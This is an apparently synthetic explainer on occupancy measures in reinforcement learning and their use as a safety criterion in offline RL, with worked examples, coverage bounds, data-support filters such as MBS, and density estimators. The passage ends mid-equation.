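# Occupancy Measures as a Safety Criterion in Reinforcement Learning

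## What is an occupancy measure?

In reinforcement learning, an occupancy measure describes how a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, distributes its time. For each pair of a state and an action, it gives the share of time that the policy spends in that state taking that action. Low occupancy can serve as a safety warning because a learned system has little evidence about what will happen next in situations that are rare in a dataset or under a trusted policy. Researchers usually work with the negative logarithm of the occupancy, which is high where visits are rare. The warning's reliability depends a good deal on which policy or dataset the occupancy describes and on how it was estimated.

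### States, actions, policies and costs

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, to make a sequence of decisions. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step t, the environment is in a state s_t. For a self-driving car, the state might include the car's position and speed and the positions of nearby cars. The agent takes an action a_t and receives a numerical reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The probability P(s′ | s, a) of each possible next state s′ depends only on the current state s and the action a. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. Running the policy from a starting state produces a trajectory, the resulting sequence of states and actions.

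A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much future rewards count. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t before it is added to the total. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduces newcomers to the standard formulation, in which the goal is to find a policy with the highest expected discounted total. Safety research often adds a second signal, the cost, which might be 1 whenever a robot touches a hazard and 0 otherwise. In a constrained Markov decision process, the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays under a limit.

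Ordinary reinforcement learning works by trial and error, so a car trained this way would have to crash to learn about crashing. Offline reinforcement learning avoids this by training on a fixed dataset, with no new interaction until the policy is finished. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the dataset as a list of transitions, each containing a state, an action, the next state and the reward. The policy used to collect the data, called the behaviour policy, chose the actions, and the states come from the distribution it induces. A new policy may well reach states outside the dataset.

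### The definition and the flow equation

The occupancy measure of a policy π is

d^π(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a),

where the sum runs over all time steps from t = 0 onward. The weights (1 − γ)γ^t add up to one, so d^π is a probability distribution over state-action pairs. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, read these weights as a geometric distribution over time, which gives a helpful picture. Suppose that after every step the run ends with probability 1 − γ. Then d^π(s,a) is the probability that the run's last pair is (s,a). With γ = 0.9 such a run lasts ten steps on average, and the first ten steps carry about 65% of the weight. The "share of time" in an occupancy measure is therefore tilted towards the near future, and a policy has a different occupancy for each choice of γ.

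In a continuous state space, d^π(s,a) is a probability density, if one exists. If a robot always starts from exactly the same position, that single point has positive probability, which no density can represent.

Nobody has to add up the infinite sum, because the occupancy satisfies a balance condition, the Bellman flow equation. For every state s,

Σ_a d^π(s,a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′,a′) d^π(s′,a′),

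where p₀ is the distribution of starting states. The left side is the total time in s. On the right, the first term is the time that comes from starting in s, and the second is the time that flows in from every pair that can lead to s. The derivation splits off the step t = 0 and observes that the rest of the sum is the same sum again, shifted by one step and multiplied by γ. Once the policy is fixed, so that d^π(s,a) equals π(a | s) times the total for s, the equation has exactly one solution. If the policy is left open, the solutions are the occupancies of all possible policies, and with known rewards and costs a linear program can search among them.

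What makes the occupancy useful is that expected reward and expected cost are both plain averages under it:

(1 − γ) E[Σ_t γ^t c(s_t,a_t)] = Σ_{s,a} d^π(s,a) c(s,a),

and likewise with the reward r in place of the cost c. The proof only regroups the terms. The left side adds up cost moment by moment, and the right side collects all the moments at which the policy was in the same pair. So a limit on expected cost is a limit on how much of its time a policy may spend in costly pairs.

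Some authors, including Han, Kim and Lee (2026) in *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment*, drop the factor 1 − γ. Their measure is then the expected discounted number of visits, and it sums to 1/(1 − γ). Dropping the factor shifts the measure's negative logarithm by the same constant for every pair. This does not change the ranking of pairs, but a cut-off chosen under one convention is wrong under the other.

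### From the occupancy back to the policy

Dividing the time in a pair by the total time in its state gives back the policy:

π(a | s) = d^π(s,a) / Σ_{a′} d^π(s,a′).

This works only in states the policy visits, because in other states it means dividing zero by zero. For visited states, the correspondence is one-to-one as long as the starting distribution and the dynamics stay fixed. *Model Imitation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) states this result and credits it to Syed and colleagues.

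Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) proved in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* that, when γ is below 1, any policy with memory has the same occupancy as some memoryless policy. Their example has a single state and two actions, one that loops back and one that ends the run. With γ = 0.9, a policy that loops exactly twice and then exits has discounted visits of 1.9 for the loop and 0.81 for the exit. The memoryless policy with the same visits loops with probability 0.70 and exits with probability 0.30, so three in ten of its runs end immediately, while the original policy always loops twice first. Policies with equal occupancy have equal expected reward and equal expected cost, but their trajectories can differ, so one may spread its cost evenly over runs while another concentrates it in a few.

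### A three-state example

Consider a vehicle with three states: Road, Edge and Crash. It starts on Road. There the policy stays on the road with probability 0.9 and drifts to Edge with probability 0.1. On Edge it returns to Road with probability 0.8 and goes forward with probability 0.2, and going forward leads to Crash. Crash is absorbing, meaning that the vehicle never leaves it. Let γ = 0.9, and write R, E and C for the time in each state. The flow equations are

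R = 0.1 + 0.9 (0.9 R + 0.8 E),

E = 0.9 × 0.1 R,

C = 0.9 (0.2 E + C).

The second gives E = 0.09 R. Putting that into the first leaves 0.1252 R = 0.1, so R = 0.799 and E = 0.072. The third reduces to C = 1.8 E, which is 0.129. Multiplying by the action probabilities splits the time in each state among its actions:

| State | Action | Probability under the policy | Occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | stay | 0.9 | 0.719 |
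| Road | drift | 0.1 | 0.080 |
| Edge | return | 0.8 | 0.058 |
| Edge | forward | 0.2 | 0.014 |
| Crash | none | 1 | 0.129 |

If each step in Crash has a cost of 1 and every other step has a cost of 0, the expected cost is 0.129, or 1.29 in the convention without the factor 1 − γ. The vehicle can reach Crash only through Edge, but it spends more time in Crash because it stays there. High occupancy therefore does not imply that a state is safe.

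### Why action probabilities are not enough

If going forward from Edge led harmlessly back to Road, the action probabilities in the table would stay the same, but the occupancy of Crash would drop to zero, while Road would rise to 0.917 and Edge to 0.083. A policy's action probabilities describe what it does once it is in a state, while the occupancy also depends on how often it gets there, which depends on the dynamics. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the same point about data, that the same behaviour yields a different distribution of states if the dynamics or the starting distribution changes.

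The gap matters most when small differences in action add up over time. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give an example from a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, comparing a trusted policy for dosing insulin with one that tends to give slightly less. The two policies look alike at any single decision. Over a long run, though, the second takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range, a difference that appears only in the occupancies.

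The appendix to the same paper gives a smaller example that is simple enough to calculate by hand. In one state, the trusted policy moves to an absorbing state with probability 1 − γ at each step, and the altered policy does so with probability 2(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, these probabilities are 1% and 2%, so a comparison of action probabilities would show little difference. Yet the altered policy spends a third less time in the first state and a third more in the absorbing state. Comparing action probabilities and comparing occupancy measures give the same result when γ = 0, because then only the first decision counts and the policy has no influence over the state in which it makes that decision.

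### Three objects under one name

Papers on this subject often refer to "the density" of a state-action pair, which can mean three things: the data distribution μ, from which the pairs in a dataset came; the true occupancy d^π of the policy that someone wants to run; or an estimate of that occupancy, made by running the policy inside a world model, a learned model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Han and colleagues use all three in one paper. They define expected reward and cost with the true occupancy, use the data distribution to express how well the dataset covers the policy, and calculate their safety score from imagined rollouts, the trajectories that a world model generates.

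The differences are large even for the vehicle above, which follows a single policy throughout. The table compares its true occupancy with what someone might measure instead.

| What someone measures | Road | Edge | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| True occupancy, γ = 0.9 | 0.799 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Raw counts in logs of 1,000 steps | 0.050 | 0.005 | 0.945 |
| Raw counts in logs that stop at Crash | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0 |
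| Rollouts in a model where going forward crashes only half the time | 0.854 | 0.077 | 0.069 |
| Three-step rollouts in a perfect model | 0.934 | 0.060 | 0.006 |

The two rows of raw counts are data distributions, and they differ from each other and from the occupancy. The vehicle lasts 55 steps on average before it crashes, so long logs consist mostly of steps after the crash, while logs that end at the crash contain none. The data distribution equals d^π only if π collected the data, in the same environment and from the same starting states, and each pair recorded at step t is weighted by γ^t. Laroche and colleagues use these weighted counts to estimate a behaviour policy from data. Their theorem also implies that if many policies contributed, and each run used one of them picked at random, a single memoryless policy reproduces the occupancy of the whole dataset.

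In offline reinforcement learning, the condition that the same policy collected the data fails by design. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that a learned policy is meant to be better than the behaviour policy, so it must differ from it and will visit a different distribution of states. By the averages above, two policies with the same state-action occupancy have the same expected reward, so improving the reward requires changing that occupancy. The distribution of states alone could stay the same, as it does when there is only one decision to make. Suppose the new policy for the vehicle drifts off the road with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1. Its time in Crash rises from 0.129 to 0.215, and no reweighting of the old logs by time step will show this increase.

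The estimate from a world model has the opposite strengths. It follows the new policy but relies on learned dynamics. *Model Imitation* writes the occupancy as a function of the starting distribution, the policy and the transition probabilities, and a world model replaces the transition probabilities. If the model is exact at every state-action pair the policy visits, the flow equation has the same solution and the estimate is right, even if the model is wrong elsewhere. If the model is wrong at even one visited pair, the error spreads to everything downstream. In the fourth row of the table, the model is wrong only about going forward from Edge, a pair with 1.4% of the occupancy, and the estimated time in Crash falls by almost half.

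Rollout length also matters. A three-step rollout from Road has little time to reach Crash, so the last row shows only 0.006. Han and colleagues calculate their score over three steps by default. One step and ten steps did no better overall in their tests, which suggests that the score is not very sensitive to the later steps it omits. The three-step score is still some way from the infinite sum in their definition.

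Errors build up over longer rollouts because each prediction becomes the model's next input. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds the accumulated error for deterministic dynamics. Let ε be the largest error of a single prediction, and let L be the largest factor by which one real step can stretch the distance between two states. After k steps under the same actions, the imagined state is at most ε(1 + L + … + L^(k−1)) away from the real one. Over ten steps, this bound is 10ε if L = 1 and about 26ε if L = 1.2. If L = 0.5, it never exceeds 2ε, however long the rollout. The key assumption is that the prediction error is at most ε at every state-action pair the rollouts visit.

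Measurements show the same growth. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) took action sequences that a car had executed in the experiment's real environment and replayed them in a driving world model. The model's predictions stayed close to the real outcomes over short horizons and drifted as the rollouts lengthened. The model also gave too much probability to the extreme negative rewards that come with collisions and leaving the road. This error is on the cautious side, unlike the one in the table, and there seems to be no general rule for predicting the direction of such errors.

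The problem gets worse when the agent uses the model to choose its actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that a planner may then exploit the model's mistakes and assign high value to trajectories that would never succeed in reality. The true occupancy also changes, because an action chosen on a false prediction changes the real next state. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes this effect from the build-up of error inside the model.

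A model's accuracy on familiar behaviour is also weak evidence of its accuracy on other behaviour. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) trained world models on data from random actions and tested them on other action sequences. Without layer normalisation, a standard way to keep a network's internal values in range, the models remained stable under random actions, but their errors exploded under the actions of more skilled policies.

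## Why can learned estimates not be trusted where data are sparse?

In a dataset of a million state-action pairs, a region with probability 10^-5 under the data distribution μ holds about ten pairs, and a region with probability 10^-7 has a 90% chance of holding none. Even ten samples are too few to reliably reveal a risk of accidents. If one in twenty visits to a region ends in an accident, about 60% of datasets with ten visits to it will contain no accident there.

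A learned model still returns an estimate where samples are missing, but that estimate comes from the model's function class (the set of functions it can represent) and from how training chooses among functions that fit the data equally well. For example, a car braking at 8 m/s² needs 1.9 metres to stop from 20 km/h and 4.3 metres from 30 km/h. A straight line through these two points predicts 21 metres at 100 km/h, but the real distance is 48 metres. The line fits both points exactly, so checking it against the data would not reveal the error.

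Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error and traced it to three causes. Some state-action pairs are missing from the dataset. Others have too few recorded transitions to estimate the true transition probabilities accurately. Training also gives the most weight to pairs that are common in the data, which may not be the pairs a new policy visits. Reweighting the data can help with the third cause, but it cannot supply missing pairs, as *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) also notes.

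### How small errors become large ones

Many offline methods learn a value function Q(s,a), the expected discounted reward after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. Q-learning, the classic method, trains Q(s,a) towards the target

r + γ max_{a′} Q(s′,a′),

which adds the recorded reward to the current estimate for the best next action. This update is called a backup, and it causes trouble offline because the maximum ranges over all actions, including those that nobody ever took in s′.

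Suppose ten actions are equally good. The estimate for one of them is exact, and the other nine have independent errors that are equally likely to be positive or negative. The exact estimate is the highest only if all nine errors are negative, which has a probability of 1 in 512. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the maximum is too high by about 1.5 on average, although no single estimate is biased. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, describes the same process, in which the maximum selects the optimistic error and later backups spread it to other states.

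Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, wrote the spread as a recursion. Let e_k be the total error after k rounds of backups and δ_k the new error from round k. Then

e_k(s,a) ≤ δ_k(s,a) + γ max_{a′} E[e_{k−1}(s′,a′)].

Training reduces the error δ_k only at state-action pairs in the dataset. If every round adds an error of up to δ, the total error can reach δ/(1 − γ), which is 100δ for γ = 0.99. In the ten-action example, if every state has the same overestimate of 1.5 and all true rewards are zero, the learned values settle at 13.5 for γ = 0.9.

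An agent that can still act in its environment can try an overrated action, receive a lower reward than estimated and correct the estimate. In offline learning, the agent can't try the action, so the error stays.

Fujimoto and colleagues showed how severe this problem can be with DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous control, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one test, two agents trained simultaneously on the same data, which only one of them collected. The other did much worse in every trial. In another test, an agent trained on a million transitions from an expert soon chose actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged. Kumar and colleagues found a similar failure on expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The returns were negative while the estimated values were hugely positive, and a larger dataset, which normally reduces overfitting,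 did not fix the problem.

The direction of the errors is partly predictable, because a value function that rises towards the edge of the data tends to keep rising beyond it. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) found that actions in the datasets averaged about 60% to 80% of the largest size allowed, but the actions with the highest estimated value almost always lay at the edge of the allowed range.

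A planner that picks the plan with the highest predicted return also tends to pick one whose return the world model overestimates. Suppose it compares 1,000 plans whose true returns and prediction errors each have standard deviation 1. The chosen plan's predicted return will be about 4.6 above the average, and half of that will be error. Errors are larger for plans that pass through regions with sparse data, so the planner chooses those plans more often than it should. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how improving the policy during training drives imagined rollouts into these regions, where model errors compound into severe overestimates.

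### Why coverage matters for safety

So far the danger is bad estimates. Coverage also limits the harm a policy can do, and the proof is one line. Suppose that for some number D,

d^π(s,a) ≤ D μ(s,a) for every state-action pair,

and that the cost c(s,a) is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(s,a) and adding up over all pairs gives

Σ d^π(s,a) c(s,a) ≤ D Σ μ(s,a) c(s,a).

The left side is the policy's expected cost, with d^π normalized to sum to 1, and the right side is D times the average cost in the data. The smallest D that works is the concentrability coefficient. It is at least 1, because both distributions sum to 1, and it equals 1 only if they are identical.

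The bound holds with equality for the vehicle in the three-state example. Let μ be the occupancy of its original policy, and let the new policy drift twice as often. Time in Crash grows by a factor of 1.665, and no other ratio is larger, so D = 1.665. The bound is 1.665 × 0.129 = 0.215, which equals the new policy's cost. If the data come from logs that stop at the crash, μ is zero at Crash and no finite D exists. The average cost in those logs is also zero, so they would look perfectly safe.

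Few policies stay entirely within the covered region. If a policy spends a share ε of its time at pairs where the inequality fails, and no cost exceeds 1, its expected cost is at most D times the data's average cost plus ε. Some values:

| Average cost in the data | D | Time outside coverage | Upper limit on expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 0.001 | 5 | 0.02 | 0.025 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0 | 1 |
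| 0.2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.3 |

In the second row, 2% of the time accounts for four fifths of the limit. In the third, the limit is useless because the cost cannot exceed 1. The last row has excellent coverage, but the data themselves are dangerous, so staying close to them guarantees little.

The inequality restricts the ratio of d^π to μ. A pair with density 10^-6 under μ does not loosen the bound if the policy visits it equally rarely. A pair with density 0.01 can raise D to 50 if the policy spends half its time there. A score calculated from μ alone omits d^π, which depends on the real dynamics and is therefore unknown offline.

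The same argument works with any non-negative quantity in place of cost, including the size of a model's error. If a world model's average error on the data is 0.01 and D = 5, its average error under the new policy is at most 0.05. Most offline learning theory uses the coefficient this way. Older theorems required one D to hold for every possible policy, and that condition can fail because of a single poorly covered policy, even when the good policies are well covered.

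### Constraining the actions

The first deep-learning remedies mostly restricted which actions the policy could take. Fujimoto and colleagues introduced batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ). A generative model proposes actions similar to those in the data for the current state, a second network adjusts them slightly, and the policy takes the one with the highest estimated value. BCQ imitates the data when it has one proposal and no adjustment, and becomes ordinary Q-learning when both are unlimited. In their tests, only BCQ matched or beat the data-collecting policy on every task.

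BEAR, the method of Kumar and colleagues, is looser. It aims to exclude actions whose probability under the behaviour policy β is below a threshold ε but leaves the policy free to choose among the rest. That helps when the data come from a nearly random policy, which a close imitation would reproduce. Their theorem bounds the concentrability coefficient for such policies, but the bound contains a factor of roughly

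1 + γ(1 − ε) / ((1 − γ) f),

where f is the data probability of the rarest state that the allowed actions can reach. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and f = 10^-6, this factor is about 90 million. A threshold on actions does not control how rare the states become.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents SPIBB, which counts how often each state-action pair appears in the data. For pairs below a threshold, the new policy copies the action probabilities of a known baseline policy, and SPIBB optimises only the remaining choices. The theoretical threshold is very conservative. In a grid of 25 states with four actions, γ = 0.95 and returns between −1 and 1, keeping the loss below 0.1 with 95% confidence would take about eight million samples of every pair. In practice, users tune the threshold. Although SPIBB counts states and actions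 together, it restricts only the choice of action, and values from rare pairs still enter the backups.

### Filtering by state and action together

Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, proposed to check the joint density of state and action. Their Marginalized Behavior Supported algorithms (MBS) start from an estimate μ̂ of the data density and a threshold b, and define a filter

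ζ(s,a) = 1 if μ̂(s,a) ≥ b, and 0 otherwise.

The Q-learning version then changes the backup target to

r + γ max_{a′} ζ(s′,a′) Q(s′,a′).

Suppose the recorded reward is 1, γ is 0.9, and the next state has a well-covered action worth 5 and an uncovered action with an estimated value of 50. The ordinary target is 46 and the filtered target is 5.5. If neither action has enough data, the target is 1. Later backups pass the reduction on to earlier states, so actions that lead towards uncovered regions also get lower values. The final policy also maximises the filtered values. A second version alternates between evaluating a policy with filtered backups and improving it.

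In effect, the filter replaces the environment with one in which every unsupported action ends the run with no further reward. This is cautious only because the analysis assumes that all values lie between 0 and some V_max, so zero is the worst possible value. If every step had a reward of −1, zero would be the best value, and the filter would steer the policy toward the pairs it should avoid. Applying the filter to a cost estimate causes the same problem, so unsupported pairs would then need the highest possible cost.

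The main theorem, for the policy-improvement version, compares the learned policy with every policy that spends at most a share ε_ζ of its time at pairs the filter rejects. It makes four assumptions beyond independent samples from μ:

- No policy's density at any time step exceeds a constant U.
- The density estimate is within ε_μ of the truth in total variation, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions assign to any set.
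- The function class can represent the filtered backup of each of its members, for every candidate policy, up to an error ε_F.
- The policy class can nearly maximise the filtered values, up to an error ε_Π.

Let C = U/b. With high probability, the learned policy's value falls short of any such comparison policy's by at most the sum of these terms, up to constant factors:

- C V_max √(log(size of the classes)/n) / (1 − γ)³, for having only n samples;
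- C (√ε_F + V_max ε_μ) / (1 − γ)³, for errors in the function class and the density estimate;
- C ε_Π / (1 − γ)², for the limits of the policy class;
- V_max ε_ζ / (1 − γ), for the comparison policy's time outside the filter.

Another term shrinks with more evaluation rounds. Unlike in older results, C comes from the chosen threshold, so one badly covered policy no longer spoils the guarantee. If an optimal policy stays mostly within the well-covered region, the algorithm nearly matches it.

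The proof first compares a policy's visits with μ̂, which introduces a factor of C, and then replaces μ̂ with μ, so any error in the density estimate is multiplied by C. Total variation is also insensitive to errors on rare events. Even an error of 0.01 allows the estimate to give a probability of 1% to a region that the data never cover, and the filter may then accept that region.

The theorem is much more useful for showing how errors scale than for certifying a particular controller. The density term has a constant of 6 in front, so with γ = 0.9 and C = 10, that term alone exceeds V_max unless ε_μ is below 1/60,000. If the error shrinks like 1/√n, this takes 3.6 billion samples. For discrete problems, the suggested threshold is b = n₀/n, where n₀ is the number of samples one wants per pair. This makes C grow in proportion to n, so the bound gets worse as data accumulate. In continuous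 action spaces, a deterministic policy has no finite density, which violates the theorem's first assumption.

### Where checking actions fails

Liu and colleagues built two small problems to show why the joint density matters. One lasts two steps and involves a rare transition. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose action A always gives a reward of 0.15. Action B usually gives nothing, but once in 100 tries it leads to a state that gives either 20 or nothing with equal probability, so B's expected reward is 0.10. If the data contain 100 tries of B and one visit to the rare state, which happened to give 20, B's estimated reward is 0.20, and the learner chooses B over A.

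Checking action probabilities does not help, because the only action recorded in the rare state has an estimated probability of 1. SPIBB with an estimated baseline would copy that action and back up its value, which is high only by luck. The MBS filter, with a threshold of ten samples, sets the value of the rare state to zero, so A has the higher estimated value.

The other problem is a ten-step combination lock, in which particular sequences of actions lead to the later states. If the data come from random choices between two actions, each action has probability 0.5 at every step, which passes any reasonable threshold. But only one run in 1,024 follows a given ten-action sequence to its end. A single lucky reward there can raise the estimated value of every earlier step in the sequence, since a policy can follow that sequence every time.

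The action-based methods did worse on the rare-transition problem, over 100 runs at each sample size, as the dataset grew and rare events began to appear in it. They recovered only when there was enough data to average out chance. Both MBS algorithms found the optimal policy in both problems when the data covered it. BCQ and BEAR failed on the lock, while SPIBB succeeded if given the true behaviour policy. In medicine, where the data record doctors' decisions, that policy is usually unknown.

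### The control experiments

Liu and colleagues then tested the filter on two standard control tasks, the first of which was CartPole, where a cart balances a pole. They divided the state space into 10,000 cells and collected 10,000 transitions, about one per cell, from a near-optimal policy, with the share of random actions ranging from 10% to 90%. Averaged over ten random seeds, MBS was the only method that beat both plain imitation and unfiltered Q-learning at every noise level.

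That comparison used the best threshold for each method at each noise level, but someone with only a fixed dataset cannot find the best threshold by trial and error. With less favourable thresholds, MBS mostly tied with SPIBB. Here a threshold of 0.001 means ten samples per state-action pair, and 0.005 means 50. Liu and colleagues suggest using the largest threshold that still keeps a good part of the state-action space. They also suggest checking how often the filter accepts the final policy's actions in the dataset's states, and lowering the threshold if it accepts too few.

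The second task was Hopper, with 100,000 transitions from a near-optimal policy that acted at random 30% of the time and added noise to its other actions. One version of BCQ included a state filter. A generative model scored how typical each state was, and the backup gave almost no value to next states scoring below the dataset's second percentile. Over five seeds, plain BCQ first improved on imitation and then lost its gains, while the filtered version kept them.

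This is good evidence that the filter helps, but the comparison did not isolate its effect. The filtered version also sampled the actions for its backups differently, and in the main comparison it could adjust actions by up to 0.1, against 0.05 for BCQ. The larger limit probably does not explain the result, because the filtered version also did better when both methods used the same limit, whether 0.05, 0.1 or 0.25. Liu and colleagues cautioned that no offline method of the time had low variability between runs or reliably stopped once it had found a good policy.

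### What later theory kept and changed

The published version, *Provably Good Batch Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2020), presents the method as using pessimistic value estimates where data are scarce. Pessimism became the standard idea, usually in a more gradual form. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) describes a penalty roughly proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times a state-action pair appears in the data. With a scale of 1, the penalty is 0.32 at ten samples and 0.01 at 10,000. A hard filter with a threshold of ten treats a pair with nine samples as if it had no data, but applies no penalty to a pair with eleven.

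Theorists also kept the aim of requiring data that cover one good policy instead of all policies. Such data are enough for small discrete problems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a 2021 result by Rashidinejad and colleagues, in which the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of states and to the good policy's concentrability coefficient.

With function approximation, good coverage is not always enough to make learning feasible. Che describes a result in which learning is infeasible in large state spaces even though the coefficient is at most 16 for all policies and the function class can represent every policy's value. One reason is that a dataset of separate transitions can contain states that no policy reaches, for example if someone placed a cleaning robot on a shelf. Those states distort the value estimates, and the learner cannot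 tell that they are unreachable. Using complete trajectories as data removes the problem, at least when values are linear in known features.

Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) proved in "On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage" that learning can require a huge dataset even when the data cover the optimal policy with a coefficient of at most 2. Their proof uses a class of only four functions, which includes the true optimal value function and can represent the backup of each of its members.

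In one construction, two opening actions have almost the same optimal value, with a gap of Δ. After the better one, the right final action is in the data. After the other, the learner must guess between two actions that the data never contain. To tell which opening action is better, the learner needs either about 1/Δ² recorded rewards or about as many samples as the square root of the number of states, which is enough to see the same intermediate state twice. With Δ = 0.01 and 100 million states, both numbers are around 10,000, and higher accuracy multiplies them. So the learner can have a short list of possible value functions and still be unable to tell which policy is safe to deploy. A clear gap between the best and second-best actions helps, as does a penalty for departing from a reference policy.

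This does not contradict the 2020 theorem for the policy-improvement version, which makes the stronger assumption that the function class can represent the filtered backups of every candidate policy.

In practice, methods have continued to constrain actions. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) still describes steering the policy towards actions with support in the data as a common strategy. *SMAC* (2026) finds that most methods keep the policy's actions close to the data, restrict the actions used in backups, or lower the values of out-of-distribution actions. Fang and colleagues use something very like the MBS filter with world models. They score how plausible each predicted next state is, end the rollout when even the best prediction looks implausible, and count the value beyond that point as zero.

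### When extrapolation works

Sparse data do not always lead to bad estimates. In a deterministic environment, a single recorded transition is enough to learn everything about its state-action pair, though in a random environment it provides little information. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, in the deterministic case, a policy that uses only recorded pairs can be evaluated without error.

Extrapolation can also succeed far from the data if the function class has the right structure. Braking distance grows with the square of speed. A model that assumes this needs only one exact measurement at 30 km/h to predict the correct 48 metres at 100 km/h, and a 5% error in the measurement becomes an error of about 2.4 metres. In theories of linear models, accurate prediction likewise depends on whether the data vary in every direction that matters for the prediction, which can hold even if most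 state-action pairs never appear. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) notes that a density ratio does not precisely capture the quality of a dataset, because its definition does not take the function class into account.

A learner that is too cautious to depart from its data may also perform poorly if the data come from a poor policy. *Budgeting Counterfactual for Offline RL* therefore weighs the possible gain from out-of-distribution actions against the risk of extrapolation error. However, the data may not show which of the two to expect. For example, the straight line and the squared law for braking agree closely between 20 and 30 km/h, so noisy measurements in that range may not distinguish them. A density score would flag 100 km/h whichever law is correct, because it depends only on where the samples lie.

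## How is a density estimated and turned into a safety score?

Most density estimators learn the distribution of their training samples, so training one on a fixed dataset gives an estimate of the data distribution μ. To estimate a policy's occupancy d^π instead, the estimator can be trained on discount-weighted samples from the policy's own runs. In offline learning, those runs would have to come from a world model, and the recent systems described below all learn their scores from the dataset instead.

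### Estimators that need only samples

The simplest estimator divides the state-action space into cells, counts the samples in each cell, and divides by the total number of samples and the cell's volume. Looking up a score takes almost no computation, and the method is practical for a problem like CartPole, which has only four state variables. But with ten intervals per variable, six variables make a million cells, and most of them stay empty. Every empty cell has a density of zero, whether it is next to the data or far from it.

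Kernel density estimation places a small bump, usually a Gaussian, on every sample and averages the bumps:

ρ̂(x) = (1/N) Σ_i K_h(x − x_i),

where x is a state-action pair and the bandwidth h sets the width of the bumps. Suppose a dataset contains five speeds: 20, 22, 24, 26 and 60 km/h. With h = 5, the estimated density at 23 km/h is 130 times the density at 40 km/h. With h = 10, it is only 3.5 times as high. Whether 40 km/h counts as rare can therefore depend on the bandwidth. Each query involves all N samples, but a fast search for the nearest ones cuts the cost, because distant bumps contribute almost nothing.

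Nearest-neighbour methods use the average distance to the k closest samples instead of kernels. With k = 2, this distance is 1 at 23 km/h and 15 at 40 km/h. In d dimensions, density is roughly proportional to 1/r^d, where r is the distance to the k-th neighbour, so the negative log density grows like d log r. With a Gaussian kernel, it grows like r²/(2h²) far from the data, so the two estimators can agree on which state-action pairs are rare and still lead to very different penalties.

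A normalizing flow is a neural network that maps each pair x to a point z = f(x) by an invertible function. Training adjusts f until the points z follow a standard normal distribution, and the density is then

log ρ̂(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The last term accounts for stretching. If f expands a small region to three times its volume, the density at x is three times the normal density at z. Scoring a pair takes one pass through the network if the network is designed to make the determinant easy to compute. A neural ODE, the continuous-time version, requires numerical integration instead.

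A variational autoencoder compresses each pair into a short code and reconstructs it. It gives a lower bound on the log density, but the gap between this bound and the true value varies between pairs, which can change their ranking. Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise in many small steps, also give a bound, but the full calculation takes about 1,000 steps. *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (Tumay, Huang et al., 2026) uses only 20 to 50 steps to save time. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2026) avoids the likelihood and uses the error of a single denoising step as the score.

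Flexible models are worth using when the data have several peaks. Suppose half the recorded drivers steer left around an obstacle (−1) and half steer right (+1). The best-fitting normal distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its density is highest at 0, which represents driving straight into the obstacle. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a flow for this reason, though only for the density of actions in a given state.

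### Estimating where a policy goes

A classifier can compare two distributions without estimating either one. It learns to tell pairs from a policy's rollouts apart from an equal number of pairs from the dataset. The best possible classifier gives each pair a probability

q = d^π / (d^π + μ)

of coming from the policy, so q/(1 − q) is the ratio d^π/μ, whose largest value is the concentrability coefficient. A probability of 0.9 means a ratio of 9, and 0.999 means a ratio of 999, so small errors near 1 matter a great deal. The classifier also needs new training whenever the policy changes. If uniform noise replaces the policy's pairs, the same calculation gives the data density up to a constant factor.

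Temporal-difference learning, the principle behind Q-learning, can estimate an occupancy without any rollouts. In a discrete problem, let m(x | s,a) be the discounted share of time that the policy spends in pair x after starting from (s,a). Then

m(x | s,a) = (1 − γ) 1[x = (s,a)] + γ E[m(x | s′,a′)],

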